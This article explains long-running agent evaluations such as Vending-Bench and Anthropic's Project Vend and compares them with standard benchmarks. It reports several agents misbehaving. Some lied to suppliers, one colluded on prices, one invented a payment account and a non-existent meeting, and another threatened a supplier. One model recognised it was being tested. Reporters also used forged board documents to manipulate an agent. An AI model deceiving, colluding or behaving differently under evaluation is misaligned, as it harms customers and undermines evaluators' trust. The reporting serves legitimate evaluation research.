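# Long-running, real-world tests of frontier AI agents, and how the results compare with benchmark scores

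## What is a long-running, real-world test of an AI agent?

A long-running, real-world test of an AI agent is an evaluation in which an AI model does a job over hours, weeks or months and evaluators judge the results. The job may be to run a shop, start a business with a few hundred dollars, or complete a project that a client once paid a freelancer to do. Most testing of AI models instead uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that evaluators run in the same way on every model. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the evaluation company Andon Labs, recalls in the conference talk *Vending-Bench* that in 2024 most benchmarks still consisted of single questions with single answers.

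Developers now sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, as systems that can work unattended, but exam questions give little evidence of whether they can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a model run a small shop to test this. The practical reason it gives is that a model's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in.

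### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, lets it act. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as sending email, searching the web or checking a bank balance. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the address and text of an email. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next call. This loop runs until the agent stops or reaches a limit.

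Suppose an agent runs a small shop and orders sixty cans of cola by email on 3 March. By 24 March the shelf is nearly empty. To reorder sensibly, the agent needs the supplier's name, the agreed price, the delivery time and any record of another order already on its way. The model has only the text that the harness sends it at each step. The maximum length of that text, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending machine business, the harness sends only the latest 30,000 tokens in most runs, or something over 20,000 English words. With that limit, after three weeks of emails, stock checks and price changes, the text sent to the model would no longer include the messages about the cola.

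The usual remedy is to have the agent keep notes. Backlund and Petersson's agent can write to a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it can search by meaning. But notes help only if the agent writes down a supplier's address, looks for it three weeks later and finds an entry that is still correct. Otherwise, the agent may order twice, pay a new supplier more, or tell a customer that cola is coming when it is not. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its shop agents make most of their false statements to customers because the correct information no longer fits in the context window or because the agent does not use a tool to check.

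The hard part of this example is sticking to a goal and keeping an accurate picture of one's situation over thousands of steps, which researchers call long-run coherence. Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because each part of the work is simple, so a failure over a long run would point to a lack of coherence rather than missing expertise.

The harness also affects the result. Harnesses differ in whether they drop or summarise old text and in how many tools they offer. In Latent Space's *Reality* (2026), a podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders say they give every model the same plain harness because a complicated one might happen to suit one model, and because if they tuned a harness for each model, they would never know when they had found the best version. The interviewers point out that the makers of the coding tool Cursor do tune their harness for each model and get better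 performance. So a score from a common harness is fair in one sense, but it may understate what a model can do with a harness tuned for it.

### From sealed tasks to live deployments

A standard agent benchmark keeps almost everything under the evaluator's control. In a typical software-repair benchmark, the evaluator starts a sealed environment, an isolated copy of a computer that contains a program with a known fault and usually has no open internet connection. The agent receives a written description of the fault and tools to read and edit files and run commands. It works until it submits a repair or reaches a limit on time, steps or money. A script then runs tests that the agent has not seen, and the task counts as solved if they pass. The evaluator uses a fresh environment for each task and reports the percentage solved. Another laboratory can repeat the procedure, and a model released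 a year later can attempt the same tasks.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that evaluators have to choose "clean" tasks with a definite end because they want to run benchmarks automatically, quickly and often. A script can check whether a program returns the right number much more easily than whether a report would satisfy the manager who asked for it. These tasks also don't usually involve people who change their minds halfway through, deliver late or try to cheat the agent. Petersson remarks in the Latent Space interview that many benchmarks also contain enough faulty questions to make a difference between scores of 92 and 93 per cent meaningless.

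A simulated business replaces the short task with a long one, while the evaluator keeps most of the control. Software simulates the suppliers, customers and money. In Vending-Bench, the vending-machine simulation, a language model writes the suppliers' emails and a formula decides how many cans the customers buy. The agent's earlier decisions affect its later results, since an order placed too late in spring leaves the machine empty in summer. Months of trading take five to ten hours of computing, and the evaluator can start again from the same opening conditions. According to Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version's headline score is an average over five runs per model, each covering a full simulated year. Profit has no upper limit, so the score is not capped at 100 per cent.

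The simulation is still only as realistic as its author's understanding of how customers behave. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then treat a complaint differently from one made by a real person. Andon Labs' founders say that rerunning every frontier model after a change to the simulation is very expensive, so they try to finalise the design before publishing and not change it afterwards.

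Another approach is to give agents real work and have people grade it. The evaluator collects jobs that someone needed done, gives the agent the same brief and files that a professional had, and asks human judges whether they would accept the result. The tasks can therefore include work that a script can't grade, such as an architectural drawing or an article. Epoch AI tried a small version in which a staff member gave agents three pieces of the organisation's own work: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article and publishing a finished article online. The standard was whether the staff member would use the output. Epoch AI acknowledges that this approach gives up some rigour and ease for a better view of real work. Grading takes time, and judges disagree about what is acceptable. Preparing the tasks also becomes expensive at a larger scale. Epoch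 AI estimates that making GDPval, OpenAI's collection of job tasks from across the US economy, took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. These tests also tend to end when the agent delivers its work, so they don't show how it would have dealt with the client over the following month.

In a live deployment, the agent faces the later consequences of its decisions. It deals with real customers and suppliers, spends real money and often has access to the open internet. Moving from a simulation to a live test can be a small technical change. For Project Vend, the shop that Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's office, the founders say they kept almost the same code as in Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts. But the live test exposes the agent to a much wider range of situations, because people make requests that no test author would have thought of, and some deliberately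 try to trick it.

Real-world tests are hard to control. Petersson gives the example of a café that drew newspaper coverage and unusual demand in its opening weeks, so a second model put in charge later inherited a different business. The tests are also hard to repeat, which Petersson calls the "N = 1" problem. One radio station run by an agent can show that a certain mistake happens, but nobody can run hundreds of equivalent stations to find out how often. Costs rise with every hour of operation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that model usage in one live test cost around $2,800 for seven agents over 72 hours, and each agent had another $300 to spend. Mistakes in these tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part.

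A live test can still have human supervision and an unusual setting. In the deployments that Andon Labs described in 2025, its staff could restock machines and help with orders for a fee, and a human reviewer could stop an outgoing email. The machines were in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, where customers tried to fool the agents several times on most days. Andon Labs values this as free safety testing but concedes that it makes the tests somewhat less realistic. An ordinary shop has fewer customers who know how language models fail.

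Some designs fall between these types. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page describes a live contest in which models think up their own businesses and compete for the most profit, which makes this live test at least partly comparative. Petersson's talk describes another method, which he calls forking. Researchers copy a live deployment at a chosen moment, keep the agent's real history of messages and transactions, and continue in a simulation where software plays everyone the agent deals with. They can then give several models the same awkward request many times.

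### Who runs the tests

Andon Labs appears most often in this field. According to AI Engineer's short company profile, *Andon Labs*, Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023 as Vectorview, Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder, and its main customers are AI laboratories. The company builds simulated tests and also puts agents in charge of real shops, a café and radio stations.

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI to inform the public, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent is estimated to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for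 dangerous abilities, including hacking. It also makes Inspect, the software framework that Backlund and Petersson used to build their vending-machine agent.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, created the Remote Labor Index. It is a collection of real freelance projects on which judges compare an agent's work with a professional's. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, gathers other evaluators' results, including those of Vending-Bench 2, and has begun to test agents on its own employees' tasks. Sage, a small non-profit, runs the AI Village, in which several frontier models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue an open-ended goal while the public watches.

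### Why safety researchers test whether agents can earn money

Several of these organisations exist because of worries about dangerous AI, and Andon Labs worked on dangerous capabilities before it tested agents on selling soft drinks. In the Latent Space interview, its founders say that they began with dangerous-capability evaluations for Anthropic, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, and that they published none of them. They then built Vending-Bench independently, as a public benchmark. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, links the benchmark more closely to the work on dangerous capabilities. It places Vending-Bench within a programme that also covered disabling safety controls and large-scale phishing, and reports that the founders cared most about whether an AI could gather real resources by running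 a business on its own.

An AI system outside human control could buy much of what it needed, including servers and physical labor. If it earned its own income, it could keep paying for both after its developer cut off its budget. Backlund and Petersson therefore describe the ability to acquire capital as a necessity in many scenarios of dangerous AI, which they call hypothetical.

Legitimate users would also pay for this ability. According to technews, the company believes autonomous businesses could make goods and services cheaper and create new ventures, provided that people supervise them and the models' goals match those of their owners. A model with other goals could spend its earnings on those instead. Profit alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so Andon Labs watches for misbehaviour, such as deception or scamming customers, as well as for business skill. Running a business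 already gives an agent a temptation to cheat, which Petersson compares to tax fraud, profitable if nobody notices. The evaluator can therefore see whether the agent cheats without ever asking it to.

Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that testing carries its own risk, because developers may train their models to do well on such a benchmark and so advance the ability it was meant to give warning of. They reply that without reliable measurements, nobody would be ready when the ability arrived. The worry is reasonable for any public leaderboard of profits, since the direct way to climb it is to make a model better at making money.

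In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own agent-run businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the company as wanting far more real-world experiments, in more fields, than it could run alone. Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would mean more accidents and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. But technews thinks the safeguards still look abstract and that a tool offered to the public may reach people who don't want to study it.

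Pion also comes with email, a telephone, banking and a computer. A system acting against its developer's wishes would have to obtain these itself, so a test that provides them leaves out part of the danger that prompted the test.

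## What can a simulated year of business show?

Andon Labs published the original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson) in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and it has to find wholesalers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. For the work a manager could do from a desk, it has email, a web search engine, a list of the stock in its storeroom and access to its bank balance. For the physical work, it writes instructions to a second agent, which can fill the machine, empty the cash box, change prices and count what is on the shelves. The main agent can then ask the second agent what it did. This setup imitates an AI manager with a person or a robot on site. It also leaves room for mistakes, because the main agent only learns what is on the shelves by asking.

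Every tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of what customers bought and any new email.

### Simulated suppliers and customers

The agent finds real wholesalers through web search. When it emails an address that exists, software looks up what the company sells, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a plausible reply. To buy anything, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email saying they have arrived.

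The formula for customers' purchases runs once a day. GPT-4o first gives each product three numbers: a reference price, the number of units that sell at that price (base sales), and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond when the price changes. The software then calculates:

units sold = base sales × price effect × day, month and weather effect × variety effect

The simulation adds some random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of units in the machine. Under the variety effect, a good range of products raises sales, while an excessive range cuts them by up to half.

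Suppose cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of ten cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20 per cent more, it loses 30 per cent of its sales and sells seven cans. If each can costs $1.00, the daily profit falls from $10.00 to $9.80. At the same price, the agent would sell more cans on a sunny June weekend than on a wet Monday in February. It doesn't see the formula, so it has to try different prices and keep track of the results.

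These elasticities are a language model's guesses, and Backlund and Petersson don't report checking them against real data. Some later simulations do report such a check. For example, *MiniCorp* (2026), which simulates a whole company staffed by agents, compares its market's price responses with published empirical studies and finds similar elasticities. The lack of a check is a small problem for ranking models, which all face the same kind of formula, but a larger one for anyone who reads the dollar scores as a forecast of real income.

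### How the models of early 2025 did

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, calculated as money in the bank plus cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task took the model's role for five hours through a chat interface.

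| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 |

Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the figures don't describe current ones. Four of the nine models tested finished with less money on average than they started with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. The human result is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from one person, who completed only 67 simulated days, compared with 222 for o3-mini. Still, that person thought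 they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task.

Sonnet's best run looked like competent management. The agent tracked each product's remaining units and average daily sales, and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human had missed.

The bad runs usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the expected arrival date in a supplier's email, the agent would tell its helper to fill the machine. Sometimes the goods arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began to describe its tool calls in text instead of making them, and achieved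 nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier that had in fact delivered, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash did no useful work for hundreds of messages, then reread an old email, noticed the date and resumed selling.

### Did the agents fail because they ran out of memory?

Filling the agents' 30,000-token context window does not appear to explain why their sales stopped. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's window filled with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window filled. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with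 one of 10,000.

Nine pairs of averages are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. A failure 51 days after the window fills might also come from the gradual loss of useful information. But the results are evidence against the simple idea that agents break down when the window fills, and the experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that a bigger window would not have solved the problem. Storing notes was not enough either, since Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read any of them back.

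Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. At $5, every run ended within 100 simulated days. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

### The rules of Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to design Vending-Bench 2, which it released in November 2025. The agent plays the role of Charles Paxton, who manages an outdoor machine in San Francisco for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but the run now lasts 365 days unless the agent goes bankrupt by failing to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days. An agent that did nothing would run out of money on day 250 and lose the business soon afterwards.

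The agent first has to find suppliers. Some quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and supply another, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain or look elsewhere. Deliveries can come late, and a supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business, so the agent needs an alternative ready. Once the goods reach the storeroom, the agent moves them to the machine. Card payments appear in its account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

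A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original version. It needs them because the harness automatically trims the history to stay within 69,000 tokens, according to an online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. According to the same summary, the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. Andon Labs puts a run's output at 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price. A business that starts with $500 could hardly afford that, so the total probably includes text that the model rereads at each step.

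The score is the bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock no longer counts, so a sensible agent would stop restocking in the last month and sell what it had left.

### One month's accounts

The following month is invented, to illustrate how the rules work. The agent begins June with an empty storeroom and machine.

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Bank balance on 1 June | $1,400 |
| 600 drinks bought at $1.10 | −$660 |
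| 300 snacks bought at $0.80 | −$240 |
| 480 drinks sold at $2.40 | +$1,152 |
| 260 snacks sold at $1.80 | +$468 |
| Takings still in the machine as cash | −$120 |
| Daily fee, 30 days at $2 | −$60 |
| Refunds | −$18 |
| Charge for tokens | −$40 |
| Bank balance on 30 June | $1,882 |

The balance has risen by $482. The agent also has $120 in the machine and unsold goods that cost $164, but neither will count unless it collects the cash and sells the goods before the year ends.

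The purchase price matters far more than the daily fee. Paying 40 per cent more for the same goods would have cost the agent another $360, or three quarters of the month's gain. Late deliveries are expensive too. The machine sells 16 drinks a day at a margin of $1.30 each, so ten days without drinks would lose about $208. An agent can afford one such mistake, but one that makes a mistake like this every month for a year ends up with a much lower score.

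This arithmetic fits Andon Labs' report that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

### What does $63,000 mean?

A bank balance has no upper limit, so there is no obvious passing score. Andon Labs therefore estimated how much a good strategy could earn in the year. Epoch AI reports this estimate as roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy.

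The estimate is a projection of how much money a good player could make in the simulation, and it implies a gain of about $171 a day after all costs. In the invented June above, the agent sold about 25 items a day at an average margin of $1.19. At that margin, it would need to sell about 145 a day to reach $63,000. More realistically, it would need to combine higher sales with much cheaper stock and a better choice of products. It would also have to find that combination early, because every slow week at the start lowers the total.

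Epoch AI concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This is a reasonable reading of the $63,000 figure, but that figure is an estimate, not a score achieved by a group of human players. Andon Labs published only one person's score for the original version, and it was below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average. The estimate supports the claim that much higher scores are possible in the simulation more strongly than the claim that an ordinary shopkeeper would beat today's models.

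Differences in earnings are also hard to translate into differences in ability. A model that earns twice as much as another isn't necessarily twice as coherent. It may bargain harder or take bigger risks, and some high scorers lied to their suppliers. An agent that forgot to restock for a month could end with the same balance as one that restocked on time at bad prices. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a simulation of vending operations across several sites, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It lists similar tests, including simulated online stores and a supermarket, and notes that some researchers now trace gains and losses to particular actions.

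### The leaderboard in late 2026

The most recent standings come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item of 15 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484, about a quarter of the $63,000 estimate. The table combines those standings with scores Andon Labs published in September.

| Model | Average final balance | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November 2026 |
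| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 (12th place) | 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September 2026 |

Most of these averages come from five runs, so small gaps mean little. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's score a margin of $1,074 either way, which is more than the gap between its score and Gemini 4 Carbon's. Claude Opus 5's margin is $2,094, well above its lead over Opus 4.7.

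The rise since November 2025 is much larger than these margins. Andon Labs' straight-line fit to successive record scores, plotted by model release date, rises by $822 a month. The line for Chinese models is steeper, at $1,047 a month, and runs about 111 days behind. If both lines continued, they would cross in October 2027, though a handful of record scores is a weak basis for that forecast.

Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, averaged over six runs per model. More expensive models do not always earn much more either. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol cost $104 in fees to the model's provider, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra, but Sol earned 93 per cent as much as Astra.

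Claude Fable 5.2's twelfth place is harder to interpret. Andon Labs found that the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it, including the three numbers behind each product's sales. 新智元 reports that it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more than necessary. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and demands for refunds. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble keeping track of earlier information. Even so, its score is doubtful evidence of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

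### Several machines in one place

Vending-Bench Arena keeps the rules of Vending-Bench 2 and adds competitors. Each agent runs its own machine at the same location, so a price cut at one machine can take customers from the others. The agents can email one another and may trade or cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents wrote under pseudonyms and learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, and they soon began to coordinate prices.

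In September 2026 Andon Labs ran four games among its three newest entrants. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three earned less than they had alone. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned about a quarter less, and Opus 5.5 an eighth less. Grok 4.7 had earned $1,300 more than Opus 5.5 when each played alone, but it earned slightly less than Opus 5.5 in these games. Arena scores depend on which models are competing, so they can only be compared within the same set of games.

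### A workday with rules

Most office jobs involve many duties and rules about how to carry them out, unlike a vending machine business, which has one goal and few fixed duties. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates this kind of office work in 56 companies, each for one nine-hour day. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook to follow and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to handle routine responsibilities while advancing a project that involves several departments. Some parts of the project can be completed only by colleagues, so the agent has to ask the right people early enough and keep track of what they have yet to deliver. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), the handbook consists of 29 documents, and new tasks and events can arrive during the day.

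Software checks the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden. The agent passes a day only if it completes every required responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 per cent of the days (39 of 56), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 per cent. Of the 18 models that Wong tested, 13 passed fewer than 20 per cent.

Under this pass rule, a small drop in accuracy on each duty causes a large drop in the share of days passed. Suppose a day contains 20 duties and an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It would pass about 67 per cent of its days. If the chance fell to 90 per cent per duty, it would pass about 12 per cent. A model near the bottom of Wong's ranking may therefore still do most of its work correctly.

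*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a similar test of programmers' work, in which agents join a simulated engineering organisation and have to piece together what to build from 26 colleagues and scattered records. The two best models' programs passed about 63 per cent of the hidden tests for the required changes, but the models completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, their pass rate on the tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they did not complete more assignments.

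Whether all-or-nothing scoring is fair depends on the job. An employer might accept a day's work in which the agent missed one email but not one in which it made a forbidden payment, yet ORGWorld's pass rate counts both as failures.

Claude Fable 5.2 came first in ORGWorld and twelfth in Vending-Bench 2, so the two simulations reward different things. A careful agent that checks the handbook and avoids risks is well suited to ORGWorld, where one forbidden action spoils the whole day. In Vending-Bench 2, the same caution can lead to small orders and high prices, while a bold agent can make up for a bad purchase over the following months. Gemini 4 Carbon did well in both, which suggests that one model can have both kinds of skill.

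### What a simulation cannot contain

Simulated customers can only do what the software allows. In Vending-Bench 2, they can buy what is in the machine, decline to buy, or ask for a refund. Customers of Andon Labs' real machines also request new products and place custom orders through the office messaging system Slack, and the agent has to decide whether a strange request is worth fulfilling.

Simulated offices have a related limitation. Wong has to check in advance that every workday has a solution, since otherwise a failure might be due to a flaw in the test. Real managers sometimes give employees impossible tasks, and part of the employee's job is to notice and report this. The software can also detect only prohibited actions that were defined in advance, so it may miss harm that nobody thought to include.

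Vending-Bench also gives every product a base level of sales, so an agent that stocks the machine at sensible prices will have customers. A new business has no such guarantee. In December 2026, the page for Andon Labs' live Make Me a Million contest listed one agent's shop, which sold same-day funeral programmes, as having made two sales and lost $503.

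## What happened when agents ran real shops and a café?

### A month in the office lunchroom

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the vending business from simulation to Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

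Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesalers. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so its orders went to Andon Labs, which did not tell Claudius this. In this first test, only the dealings with customers were fully real.

Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal objects too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It was also easy to talk into discounts. Customers obtained codes by asking on Slack, and many others used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. When an employee questioned a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was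 offering them again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.

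Claudius did some of the work well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It started taking pre-orders for unusual items after a customer suggested it, and it refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After noticing that it was 1 April, it recorded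 a meeting with security that never took place, told staff that someone had made it believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, and resumed running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what caused this episode, though it concedes that parts of the setup were deceptive. One episode in a month is weak evidence of how often such things happen. It resembles the worst runs of the original Vending-Bench, in which the agent started with a small false belief about a delivery and escalated until it was writing to the FBI.

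Anthropic blamed many of the ordinary mistakes on a lack of business tools and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant requests. The company expected better instructions, better tools and newer models to fix much of this.

### Seven machines and a one-dollar truck

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in several companies' offices. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people, but Andon Labs reported that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

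One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a Happy Hour at which everything cost $1, including special orders. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also agreed to sell $50 of store credit for each dollar paid. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

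In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A person had to approve every purchase, so nobody received a laptop. Without that check, the agents' losses could have been far larger, so their financial results from this period partly reflect human judgement.

### Phase two of Project Vend

Anthropic published a second account, *Project Vend* (2025), that December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had not trained either model for shopkeeping, but it had given the agent much better tools, including software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could set itself reminders, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it placed an order. It still could not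 pay suppliers itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase.

The business improved. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

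Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the agents gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Replacing discounts with refunds was a poor trade, because a $10 item sold at a 20 per cent discount still brings in $8, while a fully refunded one brings in nothing.

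Its bookkeeping was not careful either. One message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the business made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive tended to miss what the shopkeeper missed.

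Another new agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. This let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them.

Claudius remained gullible. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius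 then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, a decision the project's organisers had to reverse.

Anthropic also noticed that its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from customers haggling less.

### The Wall Street Journal's trial

Anthropic then installed a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and let reporters try to exploit the setups from both phases. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

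A post on the discussion site Hacker News quotes the newspaper's account of how one reporter got round Seymour Cash. She showed Claudius a document "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also forged the notes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. According to these notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

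A second agent may catch a careless discount, but it offers little protection if both agents accept the same forged document. New employees might also be fooled, but most would probably call the owner before giving away the stock.

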